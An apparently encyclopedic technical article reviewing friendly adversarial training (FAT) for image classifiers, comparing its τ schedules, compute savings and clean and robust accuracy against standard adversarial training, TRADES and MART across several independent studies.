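For their main results on Wide ResNets, Zhang, Xu and colleagues started τ at zero, so that the attacks would not be too strong for the untrained network, and raised τ by one at set epochs. All three schedules used a K of 10 and a step size of 0.007.

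| Method | Network | Epochs | Schedule for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | WRN-32-10 | 120 | 0, then 1 after epoch 50 and 2 after epoch 90 |
| FAT for TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 85 | 0, then 1, 2 and 3 after epochs 30, 50 and 70 |
| FAT for MART | WRN-34-10 | 90 | 0, then 1, 2, 3 and 4 after epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80 |

These schedules weaken the claim that FAT, unlike earlier curriculum methods, doesn't need anyone to decide when the attack gets harder. The claim holds when τ is fixed, but with a schedule someone has to decide this separately for each loss. The MART schedule also ends at τ = 4, outside the range recommended from the experiment on τ.

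Pang and colleagues independently tested schedules of this kind on a ResNet-18 with radius 8/255. They compared dozens of training choices from other papers under one common recipe, so their result is easier to interpret than a comparison of figures from different papers. They measured robustness with PGD-10, restarting the attack five times from random points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
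|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Early stopping added three to four points of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD-10, which fits the plateau that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found, but by about two to two and a half points under AutoAttack. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from testing with PGD-10, which is a weaker attack.

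The exact timing seems to matter little. The schedule that keeps τ at 0 until epoch 60 had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, so a longer period at τ = 0 does not appear to protect clean accuracy. The differences between the schedules are small, and Pang and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs.

Another of their experiments bears on the curriculum argument. They kept the full attack but increased its radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. Clean accuracy stayed between 82.64% and 82.78% and AutoAttack accuracy between 48.17% and 48.48%, almost the same as with the full radius from the start, so a brief easy phase was evidently not enough. Clean accuracy improved when training used milder examples for most of its length, which suggests that mildness matters more than the order from easy to hard.

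Small choices in the code can have effects about as large as those in the table. Pang and colleagues report that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 0.0002 and Pang and colleagues 0.0005. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages over many images, and the published FAT code holds those averages fixed during the attack. When Pang and colleagues did this with the full attack, the clean accuracy of their ResNet-18 rose from 82.52% to 83.48% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 48.75%. A fair test of FAT has to use the same settings for FAT and the method it is compared with.

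A comparison with FAT also has to run the right baseline, and the published instructions for doing so are wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a command that is meant to make their program run standard adversarial training. It sets τ to 10 and the schedule option to "False". But the program reads any non-empty text for that option as true, a common Python mistake that Murray (2016) explains in *unexpected behavior for booleans in argparse*, on the language's bug tracker. The schedule therefore stays on and replaces the 10 with 0, 1 and 2, so anyone who follows the instructions is comparing FAT with itself. The error does not affect the published Wide ResNet comparisons, because their baseline figures come from earlier papers or from models that other researchers released.

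### What early stopping saves

Most of the computation in adversarial training comes from the attack's forward passes, which produce the network's output, and its backward passes, which produce the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the simple rule that a batch with a T-step attack takes T + 1 times as much computation as a batch in ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten steps.

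*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses a finer count, which gives a somewhat lower figure. Its unit is the compute for one forward pass. An ordinary update takes 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes only 2, because it needs the gradient for the image and not for the weights. For TRADES, ten attack steps take 20 units, an extra pass over the clean images takes 1 and the update takes 6. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary update. By the same count, standard adversarial training with ten steps takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training.

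Early stopping reduces the number of passes the attack makes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Small CNN, ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 for 100 epochs with both FAT and FAT for TRADES, using values of τ from 0 to 3. They counted the attack's backward passes per training image, averaged over each epoch. Ordinary PGD always makes ten backward passes per image. The early-stopped version made clearly fewer, and fewer still for smaller values of τ.

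The saving shrank as training went on. In the first epochs, one or two steps were enough to make the network misclassify most images. Later, the attack needed more steps, and on a growing share of images it ran to the limit of ten without causing a mistake. If half the images take all ten steps and the other half stop after three, the average is 6.5. The step count also jumped slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when Zhang, Xu and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten.

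They take the rising count as a sign that the network is becoming more robust. This must be broadly right for the training images, but the count covers only those. Adversarially trained networks often overfit, continuing to improve against attacks on training images while their robust accuracy on new images declines. Pang and colleagues regard ending training early as a default precaution against this. The jumps at epochs 60 and 90 could therefore reflect better fitting of the training set as well as real robustness.

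Counting backward passes also overstates the saving, because the weight update still takes the same amount of computation. If the average falls from ten steps to five, the total falls from 23 units to 13, a saving of 43% instead of 50%. The published code also runs one uncounted forward and backward pass for each image that stops early, because it computes gradients for the whole group before removing the finished images. Including that pass can reduce the saving to as little as 35%.

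Running time may fall by even less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that FAT does not need K backward passes on each batch, but in their code this holds only when the attack fools every image in the batch. If one image among 128 resists, the loop runs for all ten rounds. The later rounds process fewer images and so take less computation, but a graphics processor handles small batches less efficiently than full ones. The published comparison counts passes, so it does not show how many hours a user would save.

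### Fitting the rule to TRADES and MART

TRADES and MART also rely on PGD, so they can use the same stopping rule. The TRADES version still starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image and takes steps that increase the KL divergence. It uses the correct label to decide when to stop, ending the attack τ steps after the network first mislabels the image, whatever the divergence is at that point.

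This combination is slightly awkward because the KL divergence grows whenever the prediction changes, even when it becomes more confidently correct. In the linear example, noise that raises the score sends the search towards still higher scores, so it takes all K steps without causing a mistake. If the noise lowers the score, the image that starts at 1.0 stops at −0.2, where the divergence is 0.16. The divergence at the edge of the ball is 0.37, so early stopping cuts the penalty for that image by more than half.

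Zhang, Xu and colleagues give two conflicting versions of the training loss. Their formula for the objective is the ordinary TRADES loss, with the cross-entropy term on the clean image, but their step-by-step description of the training loop puts the perturbed image in that term. Their code computes the cross-entropy from the network's output on the clean images, so the formula is the correct version.

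The difference matters for anyone who reimplements the method. Setting τ = K in the formula gives TRADES, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim, but in the other version it would give a method that doesn't train directly on clean images and so lacks the term that most obviously protects clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) likewise writes TRADES with cross-entropy on clean images and MART with its main loss on perturbed ones.

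FAT for MART is simpler. It finds the perturbed image with the same cross-entropy search as plain FAT and puts it into the MART loss unchanged:

$$-\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\tilde{x})\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues set β to 6. Setting τ = K again gives the original method.

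Early stopping counteracts MART's weighting on images that the network misclassifies without any attack. MART gives the KL term its greatest weight on these images, through the factor $1 - p_y(x)$. But when τ = 0 the attack stops on them at once, so the perturbed image is almost identical to the clean one and the KL term is close to zero regardless of its weight. During the first 20 epochs of the published schedule, the term that distinguishes MART is therefore nearly inactive on the images it was designed for. It becomes active as τ rises, and in the last ten epochs τ is 4, which lets the attack move these images by up to 0.028 per pixel, close to the full radius of 0.031.

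## Measured accuracy and robustness against standard adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues' main results, published in 2020, are for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with FAT and its versions for TRADES and MART, at a radius of 8/255 and again at 16/255. They attacked every network at a radius of 8/255 or 0.031, regardless of its training radius. The first three rows of the table are for a 32-layer network (WRN-32-10) and the other six are for a 34-layer one (WRN-34-10). TRADES and MART both use β = 6.

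| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT for TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT for TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
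| FAT for MART, 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| FAT for MART, 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

With a perturbation bound of 8/255, friendly adversarial training (FAT) had 2.0 points higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training. FAT for TRADES scored 1.7 points higher than TRADES, and FAT for MART scored 2.8 points higher than MART. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 changed little. Plain FAT gained 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation across its five training runs (0.4), while FAT for TRADES lost 0.6 points and FAT for MART lost 0.4.

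Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered FAT's clean accuracy by 2.0 to 2.3 points and raised its PGD-20 accuracy by 1.1 to 3.7 points. At 16/255, plain FAT and FAT for TRADES were slightly less accurate on clean images than their baselines but more robust under PGD-20. FAT for MART was still slightly more accurate than its baseline on clean images. The table has no baselines trained at 16/255, although standard adversarial training performed poorly at large radii in separate experiments.

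Doubling the radius probably reduces clean accuracy so little because of the stopping rule. If the network misclassifies an image after one or two steps, a small τ ends the attack before it reaches the edge of the 8/255 ball, so the larger radius makes no difference. The larger radius mostly affects images that the network still classifies correctly at 8/255, and training on stronger attacks against those images should help robustness most.

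TRADES users can already gain clean accuracy by lowering β, so FAT has to offer a better trade-off. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list TRADES with β = 1 at 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20. Lowering β from 6 to 1 adds 3.7 points of clean accuracy but loses 7.5 points of robust accuracy. FAT for TRADES at β = 6 adds 1.7 points and loses only 0.6. At β = 1, FAT for TRADES reached 89.94% and 49.70%, both higher than TRADES at the same β, although the gain in robustness is again within the variation between runs. Measured by PGD-20, early stopping clearly loses less robustness than lowering β for each point of clean accuracy gained.

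### The loss under C&W

The MART results look worse under C&W. This version of the attack also uses PGD, with 30 steps, but it increases the difference between the logits of the most likely wrong class and the correct class instead of the cross-entropy. Under this attack, FAT for MART scored 1.4 points below ordinary MART at 8/255 and 0.8 points below it at 16/255. Even with a larger, 58-layer network, FAT for MART reached 52.73% at 8/255 and 53.01% at 16/255, below the 53.67% of ordinary MART with 34 layers.

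For MART, accuracy under C&W is probably a better guide to robustness than accuracy under PGD-20. Yang and colleagues trained their own MART network, with 83.17% clean accuracy, and ran the attacks in AutoAttack against it separately. Its robust accuracy was 56.30% under self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 51.87% under the same attack with logit-ratio loss and 51.28% under FAB. They attribute the gap to gradient masking. FAT for MART at 16/255 has the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the table, 59.13%, but that figure is also among the least trustworthy because accuracy falls by a similar amount, to 52.85%, under C&W.

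### How fair the baselines are

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the FAT models but did not retrain the baselines in the table. They copied the figures for standard adversarial training from the paper on dynamic adversarial training, and these match what Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for their own network. The table therefore compares plain FAT with a model from a different training program, written years earlier. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps and trained for 200 epochs, while FAT used up to ten steps and trained for 120 epochs.

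The implementations also handle batch normalization differently, which affects clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used the current batch's averages during the attack, whereas the published FAT code keeps the stored averages fixed. Pang and colleagues tried both options in standard adversarial training of a WRN-34-10. Fixing the averages raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 87.38% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 51.93%. This 1.3-point gain in clean accuracy came without any early stopping of the attack, so the batch normalization setting alone might account for more than half of plain FAT's 2.0-point lead.

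Plain FAT also looks less impressive next to the earlier curriculum methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the results for these methods from the same paper. Curriculum adversarial training had 77.43% clean accuracy and 46.06% under PGD-20, while dynamic adversarial training had 85.03% and 48.70%. They conclude that FAT can outperform both, but against dynamic adversarial training this holds only at 16/255. At 8/255, FAT was 4.3 points more accurate on clean images but 2.6 points less robust.

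The comparison with TRADES is more even because both methods use the same β and weight decay, and both fix the batch-normalization averages during the attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues noticed that the TRADES test code starts PGD from a random point, contrary to the description in the TRADES paper, so they retested the released TRADES model and their own models with a random start. Under PGD-20, TRADES scored 57.18%, while FAT for TRADES scored 56.65% at 8/255 and 57.67% at 16/255. The differences were almost the same as in the original tests.

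Under FGSM, however, the random start alone changed the TRADES model's accuracy from 61.06% to 67.00%. A shift of about six points from a detail of the test casts doubt on plain FAT's largest apparent gain, from 56.10% for standard adversarial training to 65.52%. The PGD-20 tests also differ between the three groups in the table, with a step size of a quarter of the radius for plain FAT, 0.003 for TRADES and a tenth of the radius for MART. The figures are therefore comparable within a group but only roughly comparable between groups.

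The paper's strongest evidence that early stopping helps clean accuracy is the experiment on τ, which used the same program to train every network and found that clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose. The Wide ResNet table is better evidence of what the full training method achieved in 2020.

### Stopping the training instead of the attack

Stopping training early is a much simpler change to the baseline and can have a far larger effect on robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the network kept improving on the training images. They call this robust overfitting, and they also found it on SVHN,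 a set of photographed house numbers, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet.

Standard adversarial training matched TRADES when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from the run instead of the last. A 28-layer Wide ResNet trained this way reached 57.7% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. TRADES also needs this checkpoint selection, since its accuracy in their reproduction peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end of training.

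Choosing the best network by its test accuracy gives it an unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues checked this on a smaller ResNet-18 by setting aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training. The chosen network had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best one in the run, so almost all of the benefit of stopping early is available without using the test set.

This undermines the 45.80% baseline for plain FAT. Standard adversarial training stopped at the right time reaches a PGD accuracy about 12 points higher than FAT's 46.13% and about 8 points higher than the 49.86% of FAT at 16/255. The attacks differed in step size and starting point, but these differences are unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

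FAT may also have overfitted. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report its accuracy at the last epoch, 60 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, so an earlier checkpoint might have scored higher. A fair test of plain FAT would use the same rule to choose the checkpoint for both methods. In the TRADES comparison, the timing slightly favours the baseline, because TRADES stops one epoch after the learning rate drops, while FAT for TRADES continues for ten.

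### AutoAttack and the RobustBench entry

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list one FAT model on RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 with 84.52% clean accuracy and 53.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES, with the same architecture, has 84.92% and 53.08%. The FAT model is thus 0.4 points more robust and 0.4 points less accurate on clean images, a difference of about 40 images out of 10,000 on each measure. Differences in the test may have affected the gap in robustness. Pang and colleagues took the same two results from the earlier AutoAttack leaderboard and list FAT at a radius of 8/255 but TRADES at the slightly easier radius of 0.031.

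The RobustBench entry gives the paper and the architecture but not the loss or the training radius. Its clean accuracy of 84.52% is far below the 89.34% of plain FAT at 8/255 and closest to the median of 84.39% that FAT for TRADES and FAT for MART both had at 16/255. FAT for TRADES seems the more likely of the two. AutoAttack normally gives a lower accuracy than C&W, and the entry's 53.51% under AutoAttack is below the 54.36% that FAT for TRADES had under C&W but above the 52.85% of FAT for MART. In the 2020 table, FAT for TRADES also had 0.5 points less clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.5 points more accuracy under PGD-20, which resembles the differences on the leaderboard.

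This identification is only an inference. If it is correct, the RobustBench result confirms that early-stopped attacks at a larger radius can match TRADES under a strong test, but it does not confirm FAT's main benefit, higher clean accuracy at the same radius.

Better training settings work as well as FAT here. The table compares the FAT model with four networks trained without early-stopped attacks, all tested with AutoAttack.

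| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAT, RobustBench entry | WRN-34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| TRADES, original model | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES, retrained by Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 85.49% | 53.94% |
| Standard, best checkpoint, Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Standard, averaged weights, Yang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.02% | 53.98% |

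The retrained TRADES differs from the original only in its weight decay, 0.0005 instead of 0.0002. Both of its figures, averaged over five runs, are higher than FAT's. Rice and colleagues used standard adversarial training and reached nearly the same robustness as FAT, although their network is twice as wide. Yang and colleagues combined standard adversarial training with stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights over the later epochs of training and reduces robust overfitting. Their model was 2.5 points more accurate than the FAT model on clean images and 0.5 points more robust.

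One cannot judge early-stopped PGD by comparing a FAT model from 2020 with models that other researchers trained differently, since FAT could benefit from the same settings.

### Early-stopped PGD under one common recipe

Pang and colleagues made the more controlled comparison. On the small ResNet-18, early stopping raised clean accuracy but lowered AutoAttack accuracy. They repeated the test on a WRN-34-10, the architecture of the RobustBench entry. They trained with a radius of 8/255 and chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under ten-step PGD.

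| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
| τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |

The larger network behaves like the small one. With everything else in the recipe fixed, clean accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.8 points, roughly as much as clean accuracy rose. PGD-10 accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, which on its own would support the claim that the gain comes with almost no loss of robustness.

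Results under PGD-10 and AutoAttack differ most for the schedule that raised τ latest. It gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.2 points under PGD-10, but it lost 2.4 under AutoAttack. Accuracy under the two attacks differs by 4.4 points for the network trained on full PGD and by 5.9 to 6.6 points for the early-stopped networks. PGD therefore overstates robustness more for networks trained on milder attacks than for the baseline, so a comparison based on PGD alone favours FAT.

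The reason the gap widens is unclear. Training on examples just past the decision boundary may leave many images with only a thin margin. An ordinary PGD attack would then narrowly miss the errors near these images, while AutoAttack would find them because it uses different losses and search methods. Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation and warn only that stopping the attack early may reduce worst-case robustness.

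Weight decay matters more than early stopping in these experiments. With full PGD and a weight decay of 0.0002, the value used in FAT, the WRN-34-10 had 86.14% clean accuracy and 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the weight decay to 0.0005 left clean accuracy almost unchanged and increased AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points, to 52.19%. All the early-stopped networks in the table are more robust than the full-PGD network trained with the smaller weight decay. A comparison between FAT and a baseline could therefore favor either one if they were trained with different weight decays.

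In 2020, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner independently proposed a method based on the same idea as FAT, called adversarial training with early stopping. On RobustBench, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 trained this way at 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is 1.9 points higher than that of TRADES on clean images and 2.4 points lower under attack. This trade-off is closer to the one in the controlled test than that of FAT's RobustBench entry.

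### A later test with TRADES and ARoW

In 2023, Yang and colleagues added early-stopped PGD to TRADES and to their own method, ARoW, on a ResNet-18. ARoW modifies the TRADES loss so that the penalty is heaviest for images whose perturbed versions the network classifies poorly. They kept the checkpoint that performed best under PGD-10 on the test data and averaged the results over three runs at a radius of 8/255.

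| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41% | 52.68% | 49.63% |
| TRADES with early-stopped PGD | 82.96% | 52.76% | 49.83% |
| ARoW | 82.53% | 55.08% | 51.33% |
| ARoW with early-stopped PGD | 86.21% | 53.37% | 50.07% |

For TRADES, early stopping added 0.6 points of clean accuracy. The gain of 0.2 points under AutoAttack is smaller than the standard errors of the two averages, so robustness was effectively unchanged. This trade-off is better than in plain adversarial training, but the benefit is much smaller. A plausible reason is that TRADES already trains on clean images directly, so a milder attack changes only the penalty term.

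ARoW gained 3.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 under AutoAttack. Part of this change could reflect a different balance between accuracy and robustness, which ARoW, like TRADES, controls with a weight. Yang and colleagues also report ordinary ARoW at several values of this weight. At one value, it had 50.11% AutoAttack accuracy and 84.65% clean accuracy. The early-stopped version had nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy, 50.07%, and 86.21% clean accuracy.

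At equal AutoAttack accuracy, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points. This is the best sign in these experiments that a milder attack can improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness. But it comes from one small network and one loss, and Pang and colleagues' results for plain adversarial training include no comparison at matched robustness.

### What "without compromising" accuracy means

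Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness is possible "without compromising the natural generalization" (accuracy on clean images). This phrase can be read in two ways, each requiring a different baseline.

FAT is claimed to make a network more accurate on clean images than standard adversarial training does, while keeping it about as robust. The gain in clean accuracy is well supported by the experiments on τ and the independent tests. Under PGD, robustness is about equal. Under AutoAttack, the FAT version of plain adversarial training is less robust than the standard version, by at least two points on the larger network, but the FAT version of TRADES was about as robust as standard TRADES in the 2023 test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe τ as a way to manage a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which is a more modest claim than that FAT removes it.

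FAT lowers clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. The 2020 results include no network trained without attacks, but Zhang, Xing and colleagues had reached 95.29% with ordinary training on the same 34-layer architecture. TRADES at β = 6 is 10.4 percentage points below that figure and FAT for TRADES at 8/255 is 8.7 points below, so early stopping recovered about a sixth of the loss. The most accurate FAT model in the published results, FAT for TRADES with β = 1, has 89.94% clean accuracy. It makes about twice as many mistakes on unperturbed images as the ordinary network, and it misclassifies half of the test set under PGD-20.

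## Which perturbations it helps against and where it fails

### Larger training radii

FAT tolerates larger training radii than standard adversarial training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues count among its main benefits. A developer who expects strong attacks wants to train on perturbations at least as large as the attackers will use. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.06 on SVHN, using standard adversarial training and FAT with τ = 0, 1 and 3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255 and 0.15 is about 38/255. The test attacks (FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and C&W) had a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, whatever the training radius.

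Standard adversarial training worked only at the lower end of both ranges. As the radius grew, its robust accuracy rose slightly and then dropped sharply, and training essentially failed above about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. FAT maintained its accuracy under PGD at those radii. Its clean accuracy was also higher than standard training's, and the gap widened with the radius. Raising τ from 0 to 1 again lowered clean accuracy slightly and improved robustness. With τ = 3, performance declined once the radius passed 0.09. Zhang, Xu and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values. They report that FAT also allowed larger radii with their eight-layer network, with the TRADES loss and with attacks of up to 20 steps.

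The same networks were then attacked with PGD-20 at twice the radius, 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on SVHN. Training with a larger radius made networks more robust to these stronger attacks, and FAT could train at larger radii than standard adversarial training could.

The nominal radius overstates the strength of the attacks FAT trains on, because stopping the attack early keeps perturbations of easily fooled images well inside the limit. The experiments show that a developer can safely set a large radius with FAT, but not that the network learns to resist perturbations of that size.

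The step size also grew with the radius, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues set it to a tenth of ε. With τ = 3, the three extra steps can move a pixel by another 0.3ε after the first error. That is 0.009 at a radius of 0.03, 0.027 at 0.09 and 0.045 at 0.15, which exceeds the whole test radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). A fixed τ therefore became less mild as the radius increased, which may explain the decline of FAT with τ = 3. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this decline and the collapse of standard training to cross-over mixture, but they did not measure mixture at these radii.

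### One model for many radii

A network trained at one radius usually does best against attacks of that radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) proposes a single network that can adapt to many radii. It does not test FAT, but it addresses the same trade-off between clean accuracy and resistance to strong attacks.

The Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes the expected attack radius as a second input. A small added network converts this number into a scaling factor and a shift for each channel of the main network's features. Training draws the radius at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The added network increases a ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6%. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by PGD-20.

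| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.09% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Standard, 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Standard, random radius | 87.59% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
| TCN, given the test radius | 93.85% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| TCN, always given 8/255 | 87.44% | 69.80% | 45.16% |

The fifth row combines results from different settings of the network, which makes the trade-off seem to almost disappear. The network reaches 93.85% clean accuracy only when someone sets it for no attack, and with that setting its accuracy under an attack of 8/255 is only 11.68%. The last row is the realistic one because a defender does not know the attack's radius in advance. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown radius to future work.

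Even the results in the last row are better than those of standard training at 8/255 on all three measures, but that baseline is weak. Hou and Liu trained every network for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.00002, a twenty-fifth of the value Pang and colleagues recommend. Pang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 scored about ten points higher under PGD-10 than this baseline did under PGD-20. The method did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, where a Wide ResNet with the added input had 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 39.61% for a network trained only at that radius. This contradicts the general claim that one model matches or surpasses networks each trained at a single radius.

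Like FAT, drawing the radius at random (the random-radii row) makes the average attack milder, but it does so without regard to the image. Compared with standard training at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 3.9 points. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet-18, early stopping gained about as much clean accuracy and lost less robustness, even under AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the training settings and attacks differ, but it suggests that fitting the attack to each image helps.

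### Why accuracy falls under C&W

At large training radii, FAT's apparent robustness depends on the attack used to test it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under PGD rose with the training radius while accuracy under C&W fell. Above a radius of about 0.075, both FAT and standard adversarial training did poorly under C&W.

C&W here again means PGD with a difference of logits as its loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that this loss and the cross-entropy have different gradients, so the two attacks search in different directions and find different adversarial examples. They did not measure these directions. If they are right, training at a larger radius would teach the network to resist more of the examples PGD finds, but not those C&W finds.

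A short calculation shows when the directions differ. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $p_c$ its probability and $y$ the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{c \ne y} p_c\, \nabla_x (z_c - z_y)$$

C&W follows only $\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$, where $y$ is the true class and $k$ is the most likely wrong class. PGD with cross-entropy follows a weighted average of the directions towards all the wrong classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so both attacks move every pixel the same way. They also move most pixels the same way when one wrong class has nearly all of the probability not assigned to the true class.

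C&W and PGD can disagree when several wrong classes are plausible. Suppose a network gives a bird photograph probabilities of 0.40 for "bird", 0.35 for "deer" and 0.25 for "frog". Relative to the bird logit, brightening one pixel raises the deer logit by 1 and lowers the frog logit by 2. C&W brightens the pixel because deer is the most likely wrong class. PGD follows the cross-entropy gradient, which is 0.35 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.15, so it darkens the pixel. If "frog" had a probability of 0.05 and "bird" had 0.60, the gradient would be 0.25 and both attacks would brighten the pixel.

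The explanation can therefore hold only for networks that spread probability over several classes. Training at a large radius may well produce such networks, because spreading the probability limits the loss on examples that a network cannot fit. Robey and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy, that the attack may raise the loss without causing an error, applies here too. PGD would then be worse than C&W at finding errors, and the network need not have specialized in resisting PGD.

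A gain under PGD is not a gain in robustness if accuracy under C&W falls. Part of this problem already appears in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' Wide ResNets, even though their training radius of 16/255 (0.063) is below the point where C&W accuracy becomes poor. For plain FAT and its TRADES and MART versions, raising the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 added only 0.1 to 1.8 points under C&W, at most half the gain under PGD-20.

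PGD also misses errors for reasons other than the choice of loss. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, trained a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FAT and attacked it at a radius of 0.031. They attacked only images the network had classified correctly. At τ = 1, it still classified 56.2% of them correctly under PGD-20, 42.7% under C&W and 34.4% under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

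APGD used cross-entropy in this test, as ordinary PGD does, so the loss cannot explain the 22-point gap between them. The ordinary attack took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to 0.031. If it starts from the clean image, a pixel can reach the edge of the ball only by moving in the same direction at every step. A better search with the same loss found more errors than C&W did. The experiment did not vary the training radius, so it does not explain the fall beyond 0.075. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the search would require running APGD with both losses on networks trained at large radii.

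### Vision transformers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues used only convolutional networks in their experiments. These networks process an image by combining information from small neighbouring regions, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. Mahmood and colleagues used FAT to train transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after pretraining on a large general collection of photographs. Without adversarial training, these transformers correctly classified about 99% of clean CIFAR-10 images and none of those attacked with C&W or APGD.

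FAT with τ = 1 lowered the clean accuracy of the largest transformer, the 24-layer ViT-L-16, from 99.1% to 94.2%. Its robust accuracy under PGD, as a share of correctly classified images, was 47.0%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude from this figure that FAT makes transformers about as robust as ResNets. But under APGD, the robust accuracy of ViT-L-16 was only 19.6%, compared with 34.4% for the ResNet-164 at the same τ. ViT-B-32, a smaller transformer with 12 layers, had 5.9%.

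The drawback of a larger τ is easier to see on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The number at the end of each network's name is the width of its patches in pixels. τ = 10 presumably corresponds to standard adversarial training, as in the original experiments. Both robust accuracies are measured only on images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

| Network | τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Robust accuracy, APGD |
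|---|---|---|---|---|
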